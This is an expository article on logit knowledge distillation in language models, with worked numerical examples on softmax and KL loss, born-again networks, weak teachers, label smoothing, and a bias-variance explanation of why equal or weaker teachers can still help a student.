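# Why language models can learn from equal or weaker teachers through logit distillation

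## Logit distillation and the compression picture

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. In logit distillation, the student is a language model that learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Researchers devised distillation to turn large networks into small ones, and this is still its best-known use. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* describes a "big, expensive" teacher that trains a student for less, and Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the formula Google used to train small language models on a large model's probabilities.

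In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained students with larger, equal and smaller teachers, and found that many of the smaller teachers helped too. This is surprising if distillation is compression, because the teacher should then be the better model. How surprising it is depends on what passes from teacher to student, so the mechanics come first.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (128,256 of them in Lu and Liu's models). Given the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and only the differences between them matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that token $k$ with logit $z_k$ gets

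$$p(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and pretend that the vocabulary holds only three tokens: *tea*, *coffee* and *gravel*. A half-trained student produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. (Nine percent is a lot for gravel. The student has some way to go.)

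Ordinary pretraining takes its answer key from the text itself. If the next token in the document is *tea*, the target is a distribution with probability 1 on *tea* and 0 on everything else, which the literature calls a one-hot target. Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction $p$ fits a target distribution $q$: it is $-\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$. With a one-hot target every term but one vanishes, leaving the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the observed token, here $-\ln 0.665 = 0.408$. The average over all $T$ positions in the text is the language modeling loss:

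$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log p_S(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_S$ is the student's distribution, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, and lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among 12 tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that Lu and Liu trained in the ordinary way on 50 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.2 on text similar to its training data.

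### The distillation loss, with numbers

Now let a teacher read the same words and produce the logits 4, 3.5 and 0. Its probabilities are 0.615 for *tea*, 0.373 for *coffee* and 0.011 for *gravel*. This full distribution is the soft target. The distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution $p_T$ to the student's, averaged over positions in the same way. At a single position it is

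$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_k p_T(k)\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

For the cup of tea, the three terms are −0.048, +0.158 and −0.023, which sum to 0.086. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is called forward KL when the teacher's probabilities are the weights, as they are here. It grows fastest where the teacher assigns high probability and the student assigns little, which is why *coffee* contributes the large positive term.

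Some papers, such as *Gemma 2*, write the same objective as a cross-entropy. Here the cross-entropy is 0.803, the teacher's entropy (its uncertainty over the three tokens) is 0.717, and the KL divergence is the difference between them. The teacher is frozen, so its entropy doesn't depend on the student's weights, and the choice of objective makes no difference to training.

Most recipes combine both losses, with a mixing weight α between 0 and 1:

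$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

At α = 0 this is plain pretraining, and at α = 1 it is pure distillation. At α = 0.5 the example gives 0.5 × 0.408 + 0.5 × 0.086 = 0.247.

The direction the loss moves the student is more informative than the size of the loss. With either loss, a training step pushes each logit by an amount proportional to the target probability minus the student's probability.

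| | *tea* | *coffee* | *gravel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Target from the text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target from the teacher | 0.615 | 0.373 | 0.011 |
| Blended target, α = 0.5 | 0.808 | 0.187 | 0.006 |
| Push from the text alone | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| Push from the teacher alone | −0.050 | +0.129 | −0.079 |
| Push from the blend | +0.142 | −0.058 | −0.084 |

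Training on the text alone lowers the probability of both *coffee* and *gravel*, because neither came next in this document. But *coffee* is a good continuation, and it will appear in many other documents. Plain pretraining eventually learns the difference by averaging over many similar sentences. The teacher's distribution provides it immediately, by giving *coffee* a higher probability than *gravel*.

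*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) spells out the identity behind the blended row. Up to a constant, the mixed loss equals the cross-entropy against a single combined target, (1−α) times the one-hot target plus α times the teacher's distribution. The observed token therefore keeps at least 1−α of the target's probability (80% at α = 0.2), however bad the teacher is.

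### Where the method came from

Logit distillation descends from *Model Compression* (2006), by Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil. Ensembles, which average the predictions of many models, are accurate but take a lot of computation to run. Bucilă and his colleagues passed unlabeled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained a single small neural network to reproduce them. Lei Jimmy Ba and Caruana later reported in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

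"Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?" reports that a network with a single hidden layer made 23.1% errors on a speech-recognition task when trained on the original labels. A network of the same kind, with about the same number of parameters, made 21.6% errors when trained instead on an ensemble's logits for the same recordings. So a small network could represent the better solution, but training on the labels did not find it.

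The name "distillation" and most of the current vocabulary come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Its central idea is that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain information that the labels lack. A good image classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot". The ratios among these probabilities show which things the classifier treats as similar, and so how it is likely to behave on images it has never seen. Later authors call this information dark knowledge.

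On easy tasks, the wrong answers get probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. In handwritten-digit recognition, one particular 2 might have a probability of a millionth of being a 3 and a billionth of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the reverse. To deal with this, Hinton and his co-authors divided every logit by a temperature τ before the softmax. Raising τ flattens the distribution. The teacher in the tea example gives *gravel* 1.1% at τ = 1, but 7.1% at τ = 2 and 16% at τ = 4. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student goes back to τ = 1 afterwards. The gradients from the soft targets shrink as 1/τ², so multiplying the distillation loss by τ² keeps it in balance with the other loss. At very high temperatures, the procedure amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two models' logits (once each set is centered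 on zero), as Ba and Caruana had done.

In the digit experiments, a large, heavily regularized network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. Adding the large network's soft targets at τ = 20 to the smaller network's training reduced its errors to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected a single bias term that had made it predict "3" too rarely. It can only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

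In one experiment in the same paper, the teacher's advantage was more training data rather than a larger network. The team trained a fresh copy of a speech model with 85 million parameters on only 3% of the data. With ordinary labels, its test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell. With soft targets from a model that had seen all the data, it settled at 57.0%, close to the 58.9% reached by full training.

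High temperatures have mostly not carried over to language. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) applied distillation to machine translation and found that a temperature of 1 worked better than 1.5 or 2. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) also found 1 best for language-model pretraining, and Lu and Liu used the same value. A likely reason is that next-token predictions are already spread out, since several words could usually come next, whereas an image of a 2 can seldom be read as another digit.

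### Training on probabilities and training on text

People also use "distillation" to mean training a student on text that the teacher has written. Kim and Rush distinguished the two. Their word-level distillation is logit distillation, in which the student reads the original human translations and matches the teacher's distribution at each position. In their sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates the whole training set, and the student trains on those translations with the plain language modeling loss. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, classes the sequence-level method as a form of data augmentation.

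Converting a teacher's probabilities to text loses a lot of information. Kim and Rush estimated that the single translation their search procedure chose held, on average, only 1.3% of the probability that a German–English teacher spread over all possible translations. Yet their sequence-level students, trained on such translations, beat the word-level students, trained on the teacher's probabilities, on English to German and did about as well on Thai to English. More information per token therefore does not by itself determine which signal trains the better student.

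Text is easier to handle than logits. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into three smaller ones over 1.7 trillion tokens. The teacher produces about 131,000 logits at every position. The team kept only the 256 largest probabilities, at roughly two kilobytes per token, and still needed about 1.5 petabytes of disk after compression. Lu and Liu observe that most recent distillation of large language models trains the student on text written by the teacher. In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

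In logit distillation, the training text still comes from people, and the teacher only provides probabilities for each next token. The training target also includes the true next token, which limits how far a weak teacher's errors can shift it. When a student trains on text written by a weak model, it has no true next token to limit those errors.

### The compression picture

Nearly all of this work paired a capable teacher with a smaller student, and a general view of distillation grew up around that pairing. It contains three claims:

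1. A student benefits because its teacher knows more than it does.
2. A student cannot surpass its teacher.
3. A stronger teacher gives a better student.

The three claims tend to go together, but they can fail separately. A student might outperform a large teacher by combining the teacher's knowledge with what it learns from the text. This would show that the teacher's performance doesn't limit the student's, but not that the teacher's knowledge is irrelevant. Or a teacher might be so far ahead that the student can't imitate it, in which case a stronger teacher would no longer be better, but the other two claims would still hold.

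Yuan and colleagues dispute what they describe as the common explanation of why distillation works, which is that the teacher has superior knowledge. They say this belief is why people use only strong teachers in practice. The missing 3s are very strong evidence that knowledge does pass from teacher to student, but they don't rule out other benefits. Hinton and colleagues also described soft targets as regularizers, which keep a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, and it is not obvious that a teacher must be superior to provide that benefit. A decade later, Busbridge and colleagues still reported no consensus on why distillation works.

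Ba and Caruana point out that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly also makes all of the teacher's mistakes, which is a simple argument for the ceiling. The pure distillation loss reaches its minimum exactly where the two distributions coincide, so training toward that minimum moves the student toward the teacher. Results usually fit this argument. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), students from three model families all performed between an ordinary model of their own size and the teacher. For the Pythia family, the perplexities were 17.7 for the ordinary model, 17.3 for the student and 15.7 for the teacher. Panferov and colleagues' students averaged 51.8, 56.7 and 61.5 on a set of benchmarks where their teacher scored 65.0. But every student in the Apertus family is smaller than its teacher and saw far less text, so we would expect it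 to fall short whether or not a ceiling exists.

The argument from perfect mimicry is weaker than it seems, because no student matches its teacher exactly and some of the differences may be improvements. Whenever α is below 1, the student also learns from the text, which pulls it toward something other than the teacher. In 2018, experiments with "born-again" networks produced students that outperformed teachers with the same architecture. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026), which distills a different type of generative model, still grants that such a result "may seem counterintuitive."

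Better teachers make better students, but only up to a point. In early experiments by Ba and Caruana, replacing a single teacher network with an ensemble on an image-recognition task reduced the teacher's error from 12.0% to 11.0% and the student's from 15.1% to 14.2%. On speech, they trained students of two sizes under teachers with accuracies between roughly 78% and 83%, and student accuracy rose with the teacher's across this narrow range. Busbridge and colleagues tested a far wider range of teachers and found that the improvement eventually stops, an effect known as the capacity gap.

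### What "stronger" means

All three claims depend on what makes one language model stronger than another. Lu and Liu distinguish three possibilities: more parameters, more training tokens, or a lower loss. These measures often disagree. The figures below compare three of their teachers with the ordinary version of their main student. In-domain perplexity is for text like the training data, out-of-distribution perplexity is an average over 11 other collections of text, and downstream accuracy is an average over 15 benchmarks.

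| Model | Training tokens | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-distribution perplexity | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.7B parameters | 50B | 12.2 | 15.7 | 40.1% |
| Teacher, 8.0B | 10B | 12.8 | 18.5 | 39.4% |
| Teacher, 0.7B | 300B | 12.5 | 16.1 | 40.1% |
| Teacher, 3.8B | 30B | 11.2 | 14.4 | 41.5% |

The 8.0B teacher is nearly five times the student's size but worse on every score, because it has barely been trained. The 0.7B teacher was trained on six times as much text as the student, yet it is slightly worse on both perplexities and level on the benchmarks, so whether it counts as a weaker teacher depends on the metric. The 3.8B teacher was trained on less text than the student and does better on every score.

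In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, a teacher's size and training tokens affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, so two teachers with equal loss were interchangeable. Lu and Liu find much the same for in-domain perplexity when the distillation loss is weighted heavily. On out-of-domain text, however, they find that smaller teachers with a higher loss sometimes produced better students than larger teachers with a lower loss. They suggest this happened because the smaller teachers had trained on more text. A teacher can therefore be weaker as measured by loss and still have trained on a good deal of text that the student has not.

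## Born-again networks and students that beat their teachers

When a student is smaller than its teacher, comparing them mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of size. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) removed the size difference by giving the student the same architecture and size as its teacher. Because the teacher was trained in the ordinary way, a student that outperforms it has done better than ordinary training did with the same network.

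The name "born-again networks" comes from the "born-again trees" of Breiman and Shang, who in 1996 trained single decision trees to match predictors made of many trees. Yim and colleagues had already trained one network from another of identical architecture in 2017, and reported that the student learned faster and ended up more accurate. They made the student match statistics of the teacher's internal activations, while Furlanello and colleagues used only the teacher's output probabilities, at a temperature of 1.

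### The procedure

1. Train a network on the labels until it converges. This is the first teacher.
2. Create a new network with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
3. Train the new network on the same examples, with the same schedule, to match the teacher's probabilities. The labels can stay in the loss or drop out of it (α = 1).
4. Make this student the teacher of another fresh network, and repeat for as many generations as desired.
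5. Optionally, average the predictions of several generations.

In each generation, the student gets only the teacher's probabilities for examples already in its training set, and no weights or new data.

### Results on images and text

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. In the best-known CIFAR-10 result, a student had an error rate of 3.5%, compared with 3.81% for its teacher. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weak overall, because five of the eight students beat their teachers but three did slightly worse, and two of the ordinary teachers had lower error rates than the 3.5% student.

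CIFAR-100 is harder and leaves more room to improve. All four students built as DenseNets (a type of image-recognition network) beat their teachers on it, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. The smallest, with about 6 million parameters, had an error rate of 16.95%, close to the 16.87% of an ordinary network eight times its size. The best single model was a third-generation student with 15.5% error, whose line began with a teacher at 17.16%. Averaging three generations of the largest network, including the first teacher, reduced the error to 14.9%.

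Extra generations helped less reliably than the first. In the sequence that reached 15.5% error, the three students had error rates of 16.26%, 16.30% and 15.5%. In another sequence, the error rate went from 16.62% to 16.44% and back up to 16.72%. Chance strongly affects these results. Two students of the same small teacher, differing only in random seed, had error rates of 16.95% and 17.61%.

Furlanello and colleagues also tried two language models on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus. Both were built around LSTMs, a recurrent design that was common before transformers, and were trained for 40 passes over the text. Test perplexity fell from 80.05 to 76.97 (roughly 4%) for the smaller model and from 71.87 to 68.56 (roughly 5%) for the larger.

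On CIFAR-100, image students did better without the labels than with them, but the language models worked only when the loss included both the teacher's probabilities and the observed tokens. The suggested reason is that an image teacher classifies practically every training image correctly, so its probabilities already contain the label. A language model predicts far fewer of its training tokens correctly. When a document continues with an unlikely word, the teacher gives that word little probability, and a student trained only on the teacher's probabilities would never learn that it came next.

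The paper admits that its baselines were also not the best available at the time. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, 2020) used a better-tuned LSTM on the same corpus, and ordinary distillation from a larger teacher improved its perplexity only from 61.55 to 61.33. They used a temperature of 50, which may have lost much of the information in the teacher's predictions.

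### Two controls

Ordinary labels give the correct class a target probability of 1, while distillation gives it the teacher's probability, $p$. A clear photograph with $p = 0.99$ produces nearly the same push on the student's logits as its label would, while an ambiguous one with $p = 0.5$ produces a smaller push. So distillation might work simply by giving less weight to examples the teacher is unsure about, and the probabilities of the wrong classes, which Hinton and colleagues had credited with the benefit, might not matter.

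Furlanello and colleagues designed two altered training objectives to find out. The first, confidence weighting, keeps the ordinary labels but multiplies each example's loss by the teacher's highest probability, scaled by the batch average. The student learns how confident the teacher was but nothing about the alternatives. The cup of tea example would get a weight of 0.615, and training would still lower the probability of *coffee* along with that of *gravel*.

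The second objective keeps the teacher's highest probability in place and randomly shuffles all the others. In the tea example, the student's target might become 61.5% *tea*, 1.1% *coffee* and 37.3% *gravel*. This target has the right amount of uncertainty but assigns the wrong probabilities to the alternatives.

| DenseNet, by parameters | Teacher's error | Distilled student | Confidence weighting | Shuffled wrong classes |
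|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3M | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16.1M | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.42% | 17.43% |
| 22.4M | 17.16% | 16.36% | 17.16% | 16.84% |
| 50.4M | 16.87% | 16.00% | 17.12% | 16.34% |

Confidence weighting helped two networks, left one unchanged (the paper counts this as an improvement) and made the largest worse. Its average gain was 0.11 points, compared with 0.99 for real distillation. Shuffling helped all four networks, by 0.38 points on average. So more than half of the benefit depends on which wrong classes get the probability, as the dark-knowledge account predicts. But similarity between classes can't explain the gain that remains after shuffling. These shares are rough because the scores vary so much between seeds.

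Tang and colleagues found a flaw in the first control, which weighted each example by the teacher's highest probability. The argument for weighting concerns the teacher's probability for the *true* class. When the teacher is confidently wrong, the control gives a large weight to an example that should get a small one.

In their own experiments, they trained a 20-layer student with a stronger, 56-layer teacher, and with artificial teachers that kept only part of the real teacher's information. On CIFAR-100, the student scored 72.5% with labels alone and 75.9% with full distillation. When they kept the teacher's probability for the true class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes, the student reached 75.1%, about three quarters of the gain. It reached 74.3% with targets that contained only the similarities between classes and were the same for every image of a class. The teacher's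 confidence in each example may therefore matter much more than the born-again control suggested, at least when the teacher is stronger than the student.

### Smaller and barely trained teachers

The born-again paper includes a small test of weaker teachers. The 16-million-parameter DenseNet had an error rate of 17.69% when trained on labels. Furlanello and colleagues retrained it with four networks of another type as teachers, whose own error rates were 30.05%, 25.32%, 20.88% and 19.08%. The students' error rates were 24.93%, 18.49%, 17.52% and 16.79%, respectively. All four students beat their teachers, but only the last two beat the DenseNet trained on labels. Beating a weak teacher is easy and proves little, so the comparison that matters is with the same student trained without a teacher.

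Yuan and colleagues made that comparison for many pairs of image networks. In some, a small network taught a large one. In others, they stopped the teacher's training early, in one case after a single pass over the data. These are some of their CIFAR-100 results:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student, labels only | Student, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (small) | 68.38% | ResNet18 | 75.87% | 77.28% |
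| MobileNetV2 (small) | 68.38% | ResNeXt29 | 81.03% | 81.53% |
| ResNet18, fully trained | 75.87% | MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 71.05% |
| ResNet18, one pass | 15.48% | MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 70.65% |
| ResNeXt29, a quarter of its training | 51.94% | MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 71.52% |

Surprisingly, the teacher in the fourth row, which was wrong about 85% of the time, improved its student by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 points for the fully trained version of the same network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the weak teachers still helped, but by as little as 0.15 points.

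Yuan and colleagues explained this through label smoothing, an older technique that takes some probability away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. If the teacher's distribution is uniform, the blended target of distillation is the same as the target of label smoothing. Distillation can therefore be seen as label smoothing with a learned pattern in place of the even spread. On this view, a bad teacher helps because its soft targets can keep the student from becoming overconfident even when they are wrong.

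To test the idea, they replaced the teacher with a formula. It assigned 99% probability to the correct class and divided the remaining 1% equally among the others, and a high temperature then flattened the distribution. This "teacher" was not trained on images and contained no information about which classes resemble each other. MobileNetV2 gained 2.50 points from it, nearly as much as from the trained ResNet18. They concluded that regularization matters at least as much in distillation as similarity between classes.

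### How far label smoothing explains it

Ordinary label smoothing improved the same MobileNetV2 by only 0.94 points, so the two methods are not interchangeable in practice. The result is also hard to apply to language models, because Yuan and colleagues set the temperature τ to 20 in nearly all of these experiments, while language-model distillation mostly uses τ = 1. At τ = 20, the teacher in the tea example gives 36% to *tea*, 35% to *coffee* and 29% to *gravel*. Almost any teacher resembles label smoothing when its predictions are that flat.

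Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, tested on text, at τ = 1, whether distillation is equivalent to label smoothing. He objects that smoothing always makes a model less certain, because it pulls predictions toward the uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy, while a real teacher can make a student either more or less certain. He trained classifiers on four tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. On that task, the average entropy of the predictions was 0.112 with ordinary training, 0.690 with label smoothing and 0.074 with self-distillation. Self-distilled students were more confident than ordinary ones on three of the four tasks, and more accurate on all four, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. When a smaller model taught a larger one, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small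 differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the gap in entropy is far too large for that.

In image experiments, confidence fell instead. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Neural Networks in Generations*, trained a born-again line for four generations after the first network. The average top probability on the training images fell from 99.28% to 98.28%, while test accuracy rose from 71.55% to 72.52%. They then trained first-generation teachers to spread probability over a few plausible classes. These teachers were less accurate, but the best student in a line that began with one reached 73.72%, compared with 72.61% in a line that began with an ordinary teacher.

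In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) ran ten generations and also found that the teachers became less certain. When they raised the temperature of the teacher's predictions, a single student beat the best of the ten. The gains leveled off at a temperature of about 2.5. Beyond that point, the teacher's average uncertainty kept rising, but the variation in its confidence from one example to another did not. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that a useful teacher distinguishes clear examples from ambiguous ones, which uniform smoothing can't do. A general reduction in confidence can't be the whole explanation, because students improved while becoming more confident in one set of experiments and less confident in another.

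### Born-again ensembles against ordinary ones

In the born-again paper, averaging the predictions of several generations produced the lowest error rates, but averaging the predictions of several networks nearly always helps. Training three generations takes at least as much computation as training three separate networks on the labels, so the natural baseline is an average of separately trained networks.

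Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, compared two kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10. The born-again ensemble averaged the first teacher and its successors, while the other averaged networks trained independently from scratch. They trained 18-layer networks for 600 passes over the data, with strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and repeated each experiment three times. The independent networks performed better at every ensemble size, with α at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The born-again ensemble came closest at the lowest α, where each student depended least on its teacher.

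The likely reason is that an ensemble benefits from members that make different mistakes. Pham and colleagues found that the distance between each student's logits and its teacher's shrank with every generation, so later students add less and less that is new.

Pham and colleagues suspected that earlier gains might reflect badly trained teachers, since one previous study had used a CIFAR-10 teacher with 80.5% accuracy, while their own smaller network reached 95.6%. They trained the best teachers they could, and a single student still usually beat its teacher. On CIFAR-100, with augmentation, the teacher scored 78.2% and its student 80.7%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved from 97.16% to 97.40%, and in one of twelve configurations the student was no better than its teacher. Accuracy in second and third rounds of distillation mostly fluctuated around the first round's result. Sharpness-aware minimization,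 a training method that needs no teacher, reached 96.25% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, compared with 95.84% for the best distilled student.

### No new labels

The gain is hard to explain because the student has the same architecture as its teacher and trains on the same examples, with no additional labels. The teacher's probabilities come from the training labels and a random seed, so they can't contain any fact about the world that was missing from the training data.

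Imitation alone can't explain why students beat their teachers either, since a student must differ from its teacher to beat it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested this on CIFAR-100 with pure self-distillation, adding synthetic images to give the student more examples of the teacher's outputs. The student then agreed with the teacher more often, and its accuracy fell toward the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, closer agreement went with slightly higher accuracy, as one would expect if the teacher is more accurate than the student.

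*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that in self-distillation on small datasets, the students that agreed most with their teachers on test data also improved most, though none agreed completely. Failing to copy the teacher is therefore not a benefit in itself, and the student must gain something by moving closer to the teacher, even though it ends up performing better. The teacher's probabilities may be a better training target than the labels the teacher learned from. Fitting those probabilities may also regularize the student, or combine what two separately initialized networks have learned.

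## Why a teacher's guess can be a better target than the observed token

The case for the teacher's probabilities as the better target is statistical. It applies even to mediocre teachers, and it has four premises:

1. Text is unpredictable. After "She poured herself a cup of", there is a true distribution over next tokens, say 60% *tea* and 40% *coffee* (ignoring *gravel* from now on).
2. The student should learn this distribution, because its expected loss on new text is lowest when its predictions equal the true probabilities.
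3. Each document contains only one random draw from the distribution. The one-hot target is correct on average, since 60% of such documents continue with *tea*, but every single target is far from (0.6, 0.4). In statistical terms, it is unbiased but noisy.
4. The teacher's prediction doesn't depend on which token this particular document happens to contain. It has no noise of that kind, but it is wrong by the same amount every time, so it is biased.

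The teacher's guess is therefore a better target than a single observed token whenever the teacher's bias is smaller than the token's noise. This comparison doesn't involve the student's error, so a teacher weaker than its student can still provide the better target.

### The simplest case

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution, $y$ the one-hot target and $q$ the teacher's distribution. A target's squared error is the sum, over all tokens, of its squared difference from $p^*$. The teacher's squared error is $b^2$, and the token's noise, $V$, is the average squared error of $y$ when $y$ is drawn from $p^*$. If $p^*$ gives *tea* a probability of 0.6 and *coffee* 0.4, the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 when the document continues with *tea* and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 when it continues with *coffee*, so $V$ = 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.

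The blended target $(1-\alpha)y+\alpha q$ differs from the truth by $(1-\alpha)(y-p^*)+\alpha(q-p^*)$. Squaring this produces a cross term, which vanishes on average because $y-p^*$ averages to zero and $q-p^*$ is fixed. What remains is

$$\text{expected squared error}=(1-\alpha)^2V+\alpha^2b^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best mixing weight:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{V}{V+b^2}$$

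The error at this weight is $Vb^2/(V+b^2)$, which is always smaller than both $V$ and $b^2$.

| Teacher's probabilities for *tea* and *coffee* | Error of the token alone | Error of the teacher alone | Best α | Error of the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The first teacher gives the wrong drink the highest probability, but its distribution is still six times closer to the truth than the observed token is. Copying the second teacher outright is worse than using the observed token, but mixing the two about equally halves the error because their mistakes are unrelated and partly cancel.

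### What changes with more data

A student can average over similar contexts. If the corpus contains 100 of them with the same true distribution, $V$ falls from 0.48 to 0.0048. The teacher makes about the same mistake in all 100, so $b^2$ doesn't fall. For the first teacher, the best α is now 0.06, and the best blend reduces the error only from 0.0048 to 0.0045. For the second teacher, the best α is about 0.01, and the best blend reduces the error by 1%.

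The first teacher still helps a little, even though its error is about 17 times what the student could reach without it. But distillation beats plain training only if the weight α is below $2V/(V+b^2)$, which is 0.11 for this teacher. At α = 0.5, the error would be 0.021, more than four times the error with no teacher.

So a weaker teacher needs a lower α. As the data grow, any fixed teacher helps less, and setting α too high does more harm. The best α also varies within a corpus, because common phrases have thousands of similar contexts to average over and rare ones have only a few.

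### What the calculation assumes

*Sparse Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives the same condition, that the reduction in variance must exceed the added squared bias, and notes that splitting error into these two terms is exact only for squared loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, but an error in the target still changes the gradient on the student's logits by the same amount. The formula therefore describes the error in the training signal correctly, but it doesn't measure how much that error raises the student's final loss.

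The most important assumption is that the teacher's errors are independent of the student's data. If they are not, the cross term no longer vanishes, and the expected error gains an extra $2\alpha(1-\alpha)\kappa$, where κ is the average of the cross term. For example, if the teacher trained on the same document and memorized it, its prediction is identical to the one-hot target. Then $b^2$ and κ both equal $V$, and the error is 0.48 at every α. Without the κ term, the formula would give half that error at α = 1/2.

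Born-again networks break this assumption because teacher and student train on the same examples. Language models from one laboratory often share a corpus too, but a teacher trained on each document once or twice probably memorizes much less of its data than an image classifier trained on every picture hundreds of times. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) treats the teacher's probabilities as an estimate of the unknown true ones and uses a remedy called cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and takes each part's soft targets from a teacher trained only on the others.

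### Good probabilities matter more than accuracy

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat et al., 2021) develops the general version of this argument for classifiers. An ideal "Bayes teacher" supplies the true probabilities of the labels. Like ordinary labels, these probabilities give an estimate of the student's expected loss that is correct on average, but the estimate has lower variance. With ordinary labels, the loss varies because some inputs are harder than others and because chance decides which label each input comes with. A Bayes teacher removes the second source of variance. This doesn't help for inputs that have only one possible label, or for which the student's loss is the same for every possible label.

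They tested this on artificial data from two overlapping clouds of points, for which the true probabilities can be computed exactly. With few examples, a linear classifier trained on those probabilities was clearly more accurate than one trained on labels. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose toward 500.

For a real teacher, Menon and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the student's distillation loss $\tilde R$, measured on $N$ examples, and its true expected loss $R$:

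$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[q(x)\cdot\ell(x)\big]+O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|q(x)-p^*(x)\|\big)^2$$

Here $\ell(x)$ lists the student's loss for each possible label of input $x$. The first term is noise and shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term is the teacher's error and doesn't shrink, just as $b^2$ stayed the same across the 100 contexts.

The teacher's error term depends on its probabilities, not on how often its top choice is right. In the tea example, a teacher that gives *tea* 100% always picks the likelier token, but its squared error is 0.32, four times that of the teacher that slightly prefers *coffee*. On CIFAR-100, Menon and colleagues trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers and used each to teach an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the 14-layer teacher had the best probabilities, as measured by loss on test images, and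 produced the best student. In another experiment, they distorted the true probabilities without changing which class was most likely. This left the teacher's accuracy unchanged, but every distorted teacher produced a worse student than the original did.

A larger teacher can also have worse probabilities because its predictions depend more on the particular examples it trained on. Menon and colleagues trained decision trees of increasing depth on 5,000 examples and used them to teach a tree of depth 4. The deeper trees could represent the true probabilities better, but their predictions varied more from one training sample to the next. Trees of depth 6 came closest to the true probabilities and produced the best students.

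Label smoothing makes the same tradeoff, since mixing a uniform distribution into the target adds bias but reduces noise. With only two drinks to choose from, a uniform "teacher" has a squared error of 0.02. Over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it gives *tea* and *coffee* almost no probability, and its error is 0.52, worse than that of the teacher that gave *coffee* 90%. A trained language model at least concentrates its probability on a small part of the vocabulary.

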